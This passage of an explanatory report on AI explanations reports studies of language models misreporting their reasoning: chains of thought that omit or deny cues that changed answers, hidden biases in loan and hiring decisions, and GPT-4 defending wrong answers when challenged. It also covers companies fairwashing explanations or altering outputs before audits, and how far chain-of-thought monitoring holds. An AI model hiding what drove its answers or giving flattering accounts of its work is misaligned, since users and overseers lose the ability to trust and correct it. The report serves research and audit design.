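An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force in July 2026 and postponed many of the duties for high-risk systems. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a guide by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which include Article 13. That date applies to stand-alone uses listed in an annex to the Act, such as credit assessment. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives 2 August 2028 as the date for high-risk systems built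 into products.

The start date of Article 86 is less clear. The article is in Chapter IX, so the new dates for Chapter III do not cover it, and the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 appears to apply. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the Omnibus postponed the rules that define them. An applicant who is refused a loan may therefore have trouble relying on Article 86 before December 2027.

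In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles applicants who are refused credit to the specific reasons, which lenders give in an adverse action notice. The official commentary on Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender considered. It also accepts more than one way of choosing the main reasons. For example, a lender that uses a points system can compare the applicant with all applicants, or with those who scored just enough to pass.

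| Factor | This applicant | Average of all applicants | Average of those who just passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income | 20 points | 35 points | 25 points |
| Credit history | 30 points | 40 points | 45 points |

In this made-up case, compared with all applicants, the applicant is 15 points behind on income and 10 on credit history, so income is the main reason. Compared with those who just passed, the applicant is 5 points behind on income and 15 on credit history, so credit history is the main reason. Both notices would be accurate, but they would lead the applicant to work on different things. Retraining the model can also change the main reason, as in the earlier simulation of refused loan applicants.

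Aïvodji and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that European data protection law did not define a valid explanation, so a dishonest company could meet its duty to explain with a misleading one. Requiring a specific kind of explanation does not necessarily solve the problem. Under guidelines from the US National Association of Insurance Commissioners, insurers that use tree-based models to set rates should provide plots of how each variable relates to predicted losses. Xin and colleagues found that a company could manipulate one common plot of this kind.

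### What would strengthen an audit

Outcome statistics are the best place to start because an auditor can calculate them from decisions alone. If approval rates are near 50%, the measured difference between two groups has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points with 800 people from each group, and about 2 points with 5,000 from each. An auditor can use these figures to detect a fairwashed summary, and the audited party cannot change them by selecting reference rows. Auditors still need explanations because the figures do not show whether a gap has a legitimate cause.

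Auditors also need to know which group each person belongs to, and privacy law can make that difficult. The Digital Omnibus may help in Europe. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), it extends the legal basis for processing some personal data to detect bias.

When an explanation needs reference data, the auditor should choose the rows at random. The company can first number its records and deposit a digital fingerprint of the complete file, so that the auditor can detect any later change. The company could still have removed or altered records before numbering them, so the auditor should compare the totals with an outside source, such as published accounts or customer complaints. The auditor should also fix the explanation method and its settings before seeing any results, so that nobody can try several and report the most convenient result.

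An auditor with access to the deployed model can change one feature at a time and look for incoherent pairs. The auditor can also check whether the company demonstrates one model and uses another, by collecting decisions that customers have received, running the same applications through the model and comparing the answers. If the two models disagree on 2% of applications, a random sample of 200 has a 98% chance of including at least one mismatch. A mismatch may have an innocent cause, such as an update since the original decision, so the company needs to keep old versions of its model.

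The same comparison checks the company's statistics. This matters because Khan and Khan (2026) found in *The Unseen Hand* that altering a model's outputs before an audit can make both fairness measures and SHAP scores look better.

Regulators often lack this kind of access, and under the EU's AI Act they normally get only the datasets. With these, they can calculate outcome statistics from recorded decisions and draw their own reference rows, but they cannot search for incoherent pairs or confirm that the model described to them is the one in use.

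## Reasons written by language models

A language model can explain its own decisions in prose. If asked why it rejected a loan application, it will write a paragraph about debt and income. A gradient or a Shapley value is calculated by applying a formula to the model, but the model generates a written reason the same way it generates any other text, and nothing requires the reason to match the computation that produced the decision.

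The timing of a model's reasons also matters. Reasoning written before the answer, known as a chain of thought, becomes part of the text the model uses to generate its answer, so it can affect the result. Developers train reasoning models to write long chains of thought. A justification requested after the answer can't have affected it. The model generates the justification from the question and the answer, and could equally well justify an answer that someone else had inserted.

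A chain of thought can leave out what decided the answer, because much of the network's computation never appears as text. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that about a quarter of recent papers using chains of thought still presented them as a way to interpret the model. In medical AI, 16 of 42 papers did.

### The cue test

Nobody can read off a language model's true reasons and compare them with the stated ones. The standard test gets around this by planting a reason:

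1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with an added cue that points to a different option, such as a remark that a professor favours it.
3. Keep the questions where the answer switched to the cued option.
4. Count how often the stated reasons for those answers mention the cue.

Suppose the cue changes 40 of 100 answers, and the stated reasons mention it in 10 of those 40 cases. The disclosure rate is 25%, even if all 40 explanations read well. The other 30 explanations may contain only correct facts, but a reader could not learn from them that the cue changed the answer.

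The disclosure rate doesn't measure how often the cue changes a model's answers. If the cue changes 40 answers and the model mentions it in 10 of them, the rate is 25% and 30 answers have a hidden cause. A model with 4 changed answers and 1 mention has the same rate, but only 3 answers with a hidden cause.

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) introduced the test. One of its cues was a set of worked examples, placed before the question, in which the right answer was always option A. In another, the user suggested an answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that such cues systematically influenced the models' answers without appearing in the written reasoning. Turpin and colleagues also tested for social stereotypes, where a model's answer can follow a stereotype while its explanation cites other details of the case.

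*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mentioned cues significantly more often than other language models. Later in 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested six kinds of cue on exam questions from MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Young gives the disclosure rates in these tests as 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, which means both models usually left the cue out. Reasoning that omitted the cue tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length does not indicate accuracy. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites cases in which the model denied in its reasoning that the question contained any cue, although the cue had influenced its answer.

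### Disclosure rates in 2026

Young ran a similar test on 12 open models with 498 questions, using cues that always pointed to a wrong answer. The cues changed 10,276 answers. The rate at which models disclosed the cue ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had little relation to model size. The table shows the results for each cue, counted in two ways.

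| What the cue claims | Answers moved | Disclosure, AI judge | Disclosure, key phrases first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this option is right | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags in the question list it as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
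| Someone found it through unauthorised access to the answers | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4, assessed whether the reasoning depended on the cue. The other method searched for phrases such as "professor said" and counted any match as disclosure, then passed the remaining cases to three other models. Their results differed most for the professor cue. Nearly all the reasoning mentioned the professor's view, but the judge classified only about half of it as relying on that view.

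In a companion paper, Young (2026) compares three methods of counting disclosures in the same answers. The methods gave overall disclosure rates of 74.4%, 82.6% and 69.7%, and Young concludes that disclosure is not an objective property of a model. The choice of method can also change how models rank. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models when disclosures were identified by key phrases and seventh when they were identified by the judge.

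The choice of judge may also explain why DeepSeek-R1 scored 75% in this study and 39% in Chen and colleagues'. In 2026, an automated research system at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reran the Anthropic test, mostly following human designs. The resulting post, *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, reports that DeepSeek-R1's disclosure rate was close to the original when an older model, Claude 3 Opus, was the judge, and much higher when Claude Opus 4.8 judged the same reasoning.

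The rerun covered 30 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Anthropic's documentation for several models had said that the test no longer worked because newer models rarely used the cues, but the rerun found that every model still followed them. For example, when a black square marked the answers to ten earlier examples and then a wrong option, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose that option in 24% of cases. GPT-5.6 models followed wrong cues more often than most other models and rarely mentioned them. However, OpenAI's models, Google's models and the newest Claude models show users only a summary of their reasoning, which may have left out some mentions of the cues.

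People who read only the final answer learn even less. Using a rough keyword count, Young found mentions of the cue in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

### Unmentioned factors in ordinary use

Real users don't put answer keys in their questions, so several studies have looked in more realistic settings for influences that models' explanations don't mention.

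Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested seven models on hiring, loan and university admission decisions. A language model generated a list of factors that might affect the decisions, then produced two versions of each application, one with a given factor and one without. The researchers kept factors that significantly changed the decisions but appeared in the reasoning in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision flipped.

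Across 2,500 loan applications, adding a sentence saying the applicant belonged to a minority religion raised Claude Sonnet 4's approval rate by 3.7 percentage points. The model's reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the decisions that changed. In one pair of otherwise identical applications, the model described the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem when it refused the loan, but said creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio when it approved the loan.

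The unmentioned effects in hiring were also about 3 to 5 points. Gemma 3 27B favoured women by 5 points in one version of the test, and QwQ-32B favoured applicants who spoke Spanish by 4 points. Effects this small leave most decisions unchanged, but if one did change the decision about an applicant, the applicant would probably not find out from the stated reasons.

The problem also appears without any added information. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that answered yes when asked whether X was bigger than Y, answered yes again when asked whether Y was bigger than X, and gave an argument for each answer.

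Many models now also read emails, notes and web pages while they work. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open models by giving them information about a user's preferences, such as their politics, and then asking for advice on a related question. The information came either in the user's message or from a tool, such as one that retrieves emails. It either stated the preference outright or left the model to infer it.

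Between 43% and 58% of answers followed the preference, depending on the version. For all 15 models, the reasoning included a decision to adapt the answer less often when the information came from a tool than when it came from a message, and less often when the model had to infer the preference. Including this decision is a stricter standard than mentioning the preference. Telling the models to say how each source had shaped the answer did not reliably help. It narrowed the gap between messages and tools for seven models and widened it for four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models more often adapted to messages without recording it.

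### Whether an omission makes the reasoning false

When a model changes its answer after seeing a cue, the cue may not be the cause, because models often give different answers when asked the same question twice. This matters most when the cue points to the right answer. In the Redwood rerun, Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected about 15% of its wrong answers when asked again without a cue, and Claude Opus 4.1 corrected about 31%. If a model would have changed its answer anyway, reasoning that doesn't mention the cue could be accurate.

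All 30 models appeared to disclose cues to wrong answers more often than cues to right ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. The gap fell to 19 points after the researchers removed questions that a model sometimes got right unaided. Random changes of answer affect the results for wrong cues less because they seldom match the one wrong option that the cue suggests.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that when reasoning omits a cue, it may be incomplete but otherwise accurate, because any short text must leave out most of what a network computes. They took answers that a cue had changed without being mentioned in the reasoning, and replaced the reasoning with three dots. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many tests, and 60% in one. The reasoning therefore affected some answers, though in most tests the majority stayed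 the same without it.

They also separated two routes by which a cue can act. Let p be the probability of the cued answer. Then

direct effect = p(cue, old reasoning) − p(no cue, old reasoning)

indirect effect = p(no cue, new reasoning) − p(no cue, old reasoning),

where the model wrote the old reasoning without the cue and the new reasoning with it. If the three probabilities were 0.35, 0.40 and 0.10, the direct effect would be 0.25 and the indirect effect 0.30. With a professor's opinion as the cue, the indirect effect was above zero for all three small models on all three datasets. The new reasoning pushed the model towards the cued answer even after the researchers had removed the cue.

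This is good evidence that the model does not always settle on an answer first and then write reasoning to justify it. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* makes a similar case, arguing that cues often steer the reasoning as the model writes it. But that doesn't help someone who wants to know why the model chose an option. The written reasoning presents the option's merits, and the reader cannot see that it would have gone differently without the mention of the professor.

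Zaman and Srivastava's third piece of evidence is weaker. When they sampled the reasoning 16 times, the chance that at least one version mentioned the professor rose to nearly 90% for one model, though it stayed below 50% for the other two. They take the rise as a sign that the reasoning was incomplete, but the chance of at least one mention rises with the number of attempts whatever the cause. If each attempt had a 13% chance of mentioning the cue, 16 attempts would give an 89% chance of at least one mention. A user normally reads only one version. Their AI judge also found only 31% of the real mentions. However, their results from removing the reasoning held up when they kept only cases with no cue-related words.

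A cue can also make the written steps matter less. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measured which reasoning steps affected the answer. Adding a cue sharply reduced the number that did, even on questions where the model would have chosen the cued answer anyway.

### When the task needs written reasoning

The cues in most of these tests are easy to follow, since the model only has to copy an answer. If a model can't do a task without writing out the steps, the steps are more likely to show how it did the task.

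Dhoot and Hao (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, tested this on 11 models, extending earlier work by Emmons and colleagues on Google's Gemini. The simple cue stated a wrong answer directly, while the complex cue gave it in code, for example as the letter (X + D) mod 4. Counting from A = 0, X is 23 and D is 3. Their sum, 26, leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, so the cued answer is C.

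With the simple cue, models chose the cued answer without mentioning the cue more often than they chose that answer when given no cue. The increase ranged from 3 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B to 38 for GPT-5.5. With the complex cue, the increase was at most about 5 points, and models that used the cue generally wrote out the decoding. Dhoot and Hao note that some models may not have used the complex cue because they couldn't decode it or tended not to try.

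Which tasks are hard also depends on the model. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could multiply multi-digit numbers without writing anything down, while most of the others could not. As models improve, fewer tasks will require them to write out their reasoning. In these tests, though, models usually wrote out their use of a coded cue even when they could have decoded it silently.

Written reasoning can also reduce a cue's influence. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) measured how often versions of the Tulu model gave up a correct answer after the user suggested a different one.

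| Type of question and training stage | Answering at once | Reasoning first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic, earlier stage | 79% | 19% |
| Arithmetic, later stage | 90% | 1% |
| Knowledge, earlier stage | 88% | 63% |
| Knowledge, later stage | 96% | 65% |

When a model works through an arithmetic problem, it produces its own answer to compare with the suggestion. Reasoning helps much less when the question is about a fact the model either knows or doesn't know. In 109 cases where Tulu or a similar model, OLMo-2, reasoned about a knowledge question and still followed the suggestion, the researchers found no mention of the suggestion in the reasoning. Stated reasons are therefore more trustworthy for a long calculation than for a judgement the model could have made in one step, such as whether to interview a candidate.

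### Training models to give more accurate reasons

Training a model to answer correctly doesn't necessarily make its explanations more faithful. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025), training on specially constructed explanations made the models' own explanations more faithful in most settings, while training on correct answers often changed faithfulness by less than 0.01 or lowered it.

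In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) train a model to give reasoning that helps others predict its behaviour. The model answers a question with a cue and again without it. A second model reads the reasoning given with the cue and predicts the answer given without it. If the prediction is wrong, the original model rewrites its reasoning to state how the cue influenced its answer. Training then favours the rewritten version over the original.

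The score is √(a × b), where a is the share of influenced answers that the second model correctly identifies as influenced, and b is the share of uninfluenced answers that it correctly identifies as uninfluenced. A model that attributed every answer to the cue would score zero, because b would be zero. Training raised the score by about 35 points for GPT-OSS-120B. In a direct comparison, this training raised the score by 27 points, while an earlier method that trains models to mention cues raised it by 5.

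Training improved the second model's accuracy by only 2 points when it had to predict answers to related questions instead of questions with the cue removed. The improvement also did not carry over to cues suggesting that an option was wrong. The trained model seems to have learned to report one kind of influence rather than to describe its reasoning more accurately in general.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, trained models on a wider range of influences, which they found by studying odd behaviour in real conversations. In one example, Google's Gemma-3-27B explained code containing the function randomNum(max, min). Its explanation gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when the true range is 2 to 11. The model made this mistake in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the parameters a and b. The misleading names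 had caused the error, and an explanation that blamed careless arithmetic would not reveal this to a reader.

The researchers used thousands of such experiments to train models to predict whether a given edit would change their own behaviour. The trained models improved on new cases, on prompts from a different source and on the standard cue test, which was not part of their training. This improvement was much broader than earlier training had achieved. But the models were answering yes or no about a cause that someone else had suggested, and anyone with access to the model could check the answer by trying the edit. A person who asks "why?" needs the model to name the cause itself, and training models to do this gave weaker and mixed results.

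## How people use explanations as shortcuts

Anyone who can run a model can test an explanation by changing the input and watching the output, but few readers do, because checking takes time. A loan officer with fifty applications to get through, for example, has to decide quickly whether to accept each output. Readers therefore look for a quicker sign that the output is right, such as a fluent explanation in familiar terms. Sometimes the presence of any explanation is enough to persuade them.

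This shortcut is less useful when wrong outputs often come with convincing explanations. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and a reader is convinced by 90% of the explanations for right outputs and 30% of those for wrong ones. A convincing explanation raises the chance that the output is right from 80% to 92%. But if the reader is convinced by 85% of the explanations for wrong outputs, the chance rises only to 81%. Language models can write a fluent paragraph in support of almost any answer, so fluency is weak evidence that the answer is right.

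### Three biases

Bertrand and colleagues (2022) reviewed 37 papers on cognitive biases in decisions supported by explainable AI and found that explanations can reduce some biases and make others worse. *Explanations considered harmful* (Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues, 2024) cites the review for two errors that explanations can cause, confirmation bias and backward reasoning (starting from the answer and looking for reasons to support it).

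Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, even when it contradicts one's own judgement. For example, a radiologist who notices a faint shadow on a scan may dismiss it because the software marks the scan as clear.

Confirmation bias affects which parts of an explanation people notice. A doctor who already suspects pneumonia in the left lung may take a small highlighted patch there as support for that diagnosis and overlook a larger one on the hospital's label in the corner of the image.

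The third bias is an illusion of understanding. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that people overestimate how well they understand complex things. An applicant who reads that debt was the main reason for a refusal may feel sure that paying off a little of it would change the decision, but an attribution score doesn't show that.

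### Trust, agreement and correct decisions

People's stated trust in a system may not match whether they follow its advice. How often they agree with the model is a better guide to their behaviour, but more agreement helps only when the model is right. To measure overreliance, researchers have to count separately how often people agree with the model when it is wrong.

*When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested AI explanations with 257 medical students, who made 3,855 diagnostic decisions. Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 percentage points in the 73% of cases where the AI was right, but lowered it where the AI was wrong. Because the AI was usually right, an average over all cases could show an improvement and hide the harm.

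*Confident Teacher, Confident Student?* (2024) found a similar pattern in image classification. Explanations improved people's performance while they worked with the AI, but also made them more likely to follow its wrong predictions. The explanations did not notably improve long-term learning.

How often people agree with an AI doesn't show how well they spot its errors. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) studied parole decisions with 48 participants. They agreed with the AI 58.9% of the time without explanations and 56.6% of the time with explanations about fairness, a difference that was not significant. Even a clear fall would not have shown that people had become better at spotting errors, because the measure counted agreement with both right and wrong advice.

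### Explanations with nothing in them

Danry and colleagues cite a 1978 psychology experiment by Langer and colleagues in which people were more likely to grant a request that came with a reason, even a trivial or nonsensical one.

Eiband and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to software, using "placebic" explanations that had the form of a justification but contained no relevant information. According to Cabitza and colleagues, these explanations produced about as much trust as real ones. This finding doesn't show that anyone made a worse decision.

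In *Rethinking Explainable AI*, Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2025) showed 50 people maps with several routes, each marked with its travel time, and asked them to pick one. Participants then saw a recommendation, typically for a longer route, and chose again. Four programs each explained the recommendation in a different way, but none gave a real justification.

| Style of explanation | How often people switched | Share who chose to install the program |
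| --- | --- | --- |
| Long text, true but uninformative | over 43% | 40% |
| Comparison with slower routes only | over 43% | 38% |
| General formulas about distance and speed | 15% | 6% |
| Flattery | 18% | 4% |

Of the 50 participants, 44 switched at least once, and only 12% declined to install any of the programs in their car.

The researchers also tested a program that listed the routes in a table by speed and made a false recommendation without explaining it. It persuaded people 10.7% of the time. The gap between that figure and 43% probably overstates the effect of the explanations, because the table also made it easy to see that the recommended route was slow. Formulas and flattery did only a little better than no explanation, so people were not responding to just any text.

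An uninformative explanation can also leave people with a worse understanding of the model. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) tested 1,150 online participants, some of whom saw explanations while learning how an image classifier behaved. Uninformative explanations made people worse at predicting the classifier's decisions.

### Misleading accounts of a model

In *How do I fool you?* (2019), Lakkaraju and Bastani tested whether a misleading explanation could make people trust a model they would otherwise reject. The participants were law students, and the model advised on bail, which a judge should grant only to defendants who are unlikely to flee or commit another crime. The researchers built the model from readable rules, so they could compare people's trust in the actual rules with their reactions to an explanation.

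The misleading rules resembled the fairwashed summaries described earlier. *When Bias Backfires* (Kuhl and Bush, 2025) reports that the misleading explanations led people to place undue trust in a model they did not consider trustworthy. The study measured trust in the model, so it doesn't show how much worse the students' own bail decisions would have been.

Schneider, Meske and Vlachos (2020), in *Deceptive AI Explanations*, altered Grad-CAM explanations of a text classifier by removing certain words or multiplying the scores by random amounts. In other cases, they reported a false label and gave an explanation that supported it. They analysed 3,500 answers from 140 of the experiment's 200 participants. The deceptive explanations fooled people, but software trained on labelled examples detected even minor alterations more than 80% of the time.

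Schneider and colleagues also prove that only people who know the subject can detect some consistent lies. If a system calls every cat a dog and every dog a cat, and gives suitable reasons each time, only someone who knows what cats and dogs look like will notice. People who know little about a subject are therefore the most exposed to such lies, and they also have the most reason to ask for an explanation.

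*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) cites some studies in which even incorrect explanations raised trust and others in which nonsensical or inaccurate ones lowered it. One likely reason is that some false explanations are much easier to recognise than others.

### False reasons for correct advice

An explanation can be wrong even when the advice is right. Cabitza and colleagues tested this on 22 master's students in artificial intelligence, who solved 19 logic puzzles with a simulated version of ChatGPT. Its answer was right for 13 puzzles, but 6 of those answers came with misleading explanations. In one puzzle, the odd word out was "flowers" because the others were names of flowers, but the explanation given was that the others were colours.

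When the advice was right, students were significantly less accurate if the explanation was misleading. Students who did worse overall were affected more. Their confidence in their answers did not differ significantly between the two kinds of explanation, so there was no sign that they noticed a problem.

The advice was correct, so the extra errors must have come from students who chose a different answer, which is the opposite of overreliance. Cabitza and colleagues suggest that the explanations satisfied the students, who then failed to check the advice, but this can't fully account for the errors. The result is tentative because the two kinds of explanation came with different puzzles. However, Cabitza and colleagues report that the puzzles with misleading explanations were easier, which would make the effect look smaller than it was.

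*Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, tested whether false explanations do lasting damage. With an AI's help, 160 people classified photographs of buildings into three architectural styles. The AI's classifications were always correct, but its explanations, written by GPT-4o, were correct for one group and described the wrong style for another. Everyone then classified six new photographs without help.

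| Help in the main task | Accuracy with help | Accuracy afterwards | Stated trust in AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% | 46.3% |
| Classification only | 87.9% | 65.4% | 44.7% |
| Classification and correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% | 48.8% |
| Classification and incorrect explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% | 47.1% |

With the AI's help, people who saw incorrect explanations did significantly worse than people who saw correct ones, but not significantly worse than people who saw only the classification. Trust was slightly higher among people who saw explanations, whether correct or incorrect.

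The evidence for impaired knowledge after the AI was gone is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. People who had seen correct explanations were later 72.5% accurate, against 63.3% for those who had seen incorrect ones, but this difference was not significant (p = .085, where the usual cut-off is .05). Accuracy fell sharply once the help stopped, but it fell almost as much for people who had seen no explanations. Much of the fall came from losing the AI's advice, which had always been correct. People who had seen incorrect explanations still scored 11 percentage points higher than on their first attempts.

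A written test in which participants described each style provides better evidence of lasting harm. Those who had seen incorrect explanations scored 54.6%, significantly lower than the 62.4% scored by those who had seen only the classifications. So people could learn to recognise a style reasonably well and still give wrong reasons for their choice. This would matter to a student or a trainee doctor, who has to apply the reasons to new cases.

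### Arguments for a wrong answer

A written explanation can make a wrong answer more persuasive. Danry and colleagues asked 589 people to rate statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), then showed them an AI's verdict and let them revise their ratings. Some people saw only the verdict, such as "This is false", and others also saw a reason generated by GPT-3. The researchers had selected the reasons for quality.

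Wrong labels on news headlines, given without a reason, raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a reason increased both effects by a little under half, raising belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowering belief in true ones by a further 0.72. Most of the total change therefore came from the labels.

The paper's title instead compares deceptive explanations with honest ones. Deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. This may overstate the power of deception, because deceptive explanations had more room to change ratings if people's first ratings were mostly on the right side of the scale. For example, someone who already rates a true headline at 4 can move only one point towards the truth but three points away from it.

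People who did well on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly better at resisting the deceptive explanations. People who reported more trust in AI were more likely to follow wrong labels, but their trust did not significantly change how much adding reasons swayed them. The logic of the explanation mattered more. People found explanations less credible when the reasons didn't support the conclusion, though checking the logic would not expose a valid argument based on false facts.

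iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* describes a study at MIT Solve, which runs a competition for projects with social benefits. Evaluators screened real submissions on their own, with a language model's recommendation, or with a recommendation and a written explanation. The recommendation alone improved their decisions. When it came with an explanation, evaluators followed it more often, but their decisions did not improve.

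Asking the model to justify its answer further may not help. An article by Dylan Walsh for the MIT Sloan School of Management describes a study of 72 consultants who tried to check GPT-4's answers while solving a business problem. The harder they pushed back, the more intensely GPT-4 defended its original answer. A user who takes persistence as a sign of knowledge could become more confident in a wrong answer.

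### Explanations of biased recommendations

Kuhl and Bush studied what happens when people work with a biased system and then decide alone. Participants acted as hiring managers and chose between two candidates at a time. They made 20 decisions alone, then 20 with an AI's recommendations, then 20 more alone. When the choice was between a man and a woman, the system always recommended the man to some participants and always the woman to others.

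Half the participants also saw a counterfactual explanation, for example that a candidate would have been recommended with a higher education score. The explanation was false and hid the program's discrimination. The program chose by gender, so a higher score would have changed nothing.

People followed the recommendations about 70% of the time when the candidates were similarly qualified. Only 8 of the 294 people noticed any systematic bias. Explanations did not significantly change how often people followed the recommendations or how much they said they trusted them.

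In the final 20 decisions, people who had seen no explanations shifted towards the gender the AI had favoured, while people who had seen explanations shifted towards the other one. Kuhl and Bush suggest that the explanations made people sense the bias and overcorrect, but this is a guess, since almost nobody reported noticing it. The analysis covered only the 130 participants who had judged equally qualified pairs both before and after using the AI. It tested whether the two groups' shifts differed, not whether each shift was reliable by itself. Overcorrecting would also not make hiring fairer, because it replaces one bias with another.

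### Feeling that a system is transparent

Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, in *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), studied why explanations might lead people to follow wrong advice. They asked 200 people to judge whether each of 12 used cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Participants answered, saw the AI's answer, and could then change their own. About half also saw SHAP explanations. The researchers altered the inputs so that the AI was right only 50% of the time.

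Over the 12 cars, participants changed an average of about 1.0 right answers to wrong ones and 0.6 wrong answers to right ones, so the advice made their answers slightly less accurate overall.

Participants also rated how transparent the system seemed, how competent it was, and how far it was responsible for the result. The researchers used these ratings to split the link between perceived transparency and following wrong advice into three parts, in standardised units:

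- a direct link of −0.26, so people who found the system transparent switched to wrong answers less often when the other ratings were equal
- a link of +0.21 through belief in the system's competence
- a link of +0.22 through a sense that the system was responsible for the result.

Together these come to +0.17, so people who felt they could see how the system worked were somewhat more likely to follow its wrong advice. The total link with following right advice was also +0.17, which suggests that they followed the system more whether or not it was right.

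These links are correlations between ratings and behaviour, since the experiment randomised only whether people saw explanations. Seeing explanations raised perceived transparency only slightly. Its correlation with switching to wrong answers was 0.105, which is not significant because a sample of 200 people requires about 0.14. The study plausibly explains how a feeling of transparency could lead to overreliance, but it doesn't show that the SHAP explanations caused more errors.

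### When explanations help people find errors

Many studies find that explanations add little to the AI's answer. *Trustworthy Human Computation* (2022), a survey, describes an experiment in which an AI's predictions about reoffending and income made people more accurate, but LIME explanations of those predictions had no further effect. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that explanations rarely help because they rarely let people verify the answer.

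The exceptions fit this argument. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat checking as a trade-off between effort and benefit. As Spitzer and colleagues summarise it, an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking easier.

Suppose an AI that flags errors in invoices is wrong 10% of the time, and each mistake costs £50. Checking one answer is worth at most £5. If a check takes 15 minutes of a clerk's time at £30 an hour, it costs £7.50, so accepting the answer unchecked is cheaper. If the explanation points to two identical charges on lines 12 and 31, the check takes a minute and costs 50p. A paragraph about unusual billing patterns might sound just as good, but the clerk would still need 15 minutes to check the answer.

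*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared two tasks that differ in this way. One used Raven's matrices, visual puzzles in which people work out the missing panel in a grid of shapes. The other used written logic questions from the LSAT, the US law-school admission test. The participants were university students.

In the first experiment, 27 students answered each visual puzzle alone, then saw the AI's answer, and finally an explanation. Seeing the answer raised their accuracy from 37% to 50% but barely changed their average confidence. The explanation then raised average confidence from 3.6 to 3.8 out of 5, while accuracy stayed about the same, at 49%.

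In the next two experiments, each group of 20 students got a different kind of help. The AI answered six out of ten questions correctly. The table shows how often students agreed with the AI's right answers and how often they found the right answer when the AI was wrong (which Cohen and colleagues call error recovery).

| Task and help | Agreed when AI was right | Error recovery | Overall accuracy |
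| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Visual, written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Visual, probability for each option | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT, AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT, written explanation by AI | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| LSAT, explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| LSAT, probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

On the visual puzzles, people recovered 30 times out of 80 when shown probabilities and 13 times out of 80 when shown written explanations. But the counts are small, and in the revised version of the paper the differences between the types of help were not significant (p = .055). The probabilities and explanations also came from different models, and one model's mistakes may have been easier to spot. The result justifies further tests but doesn't prove that showing probabilities is better.

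On the LSAT questions, explanations from ChatGPT-5 did best on every measure. They raised accuracy to 72.5%, above the 60% that people would have reached by accepting every answer, and the differences in accuracy were significant. The evidence on recovery is slightly less certain because the paper reports the same test result for recovery as for accuracy, which may be a copying error. People still failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes.

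One likely reason for the contrast is that readers can compare a written argument with a written question line by line, but they have to translate a description of shapes back into a picture. Cohen and colleagues offer this explanation but can't confirm it, because the tasks also used different models. Probabilities worked less well on the LSAT partly because the model often gave wrong answers a very high probability.

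In both of these experiments, the type of help with the highest average trust rating also had the highest accuracy, although the differences in trust were not significant. Nobody could have counted on this match in advance, because confidence rose without any gain in accuracy in the first experiment.

### Getting people to check

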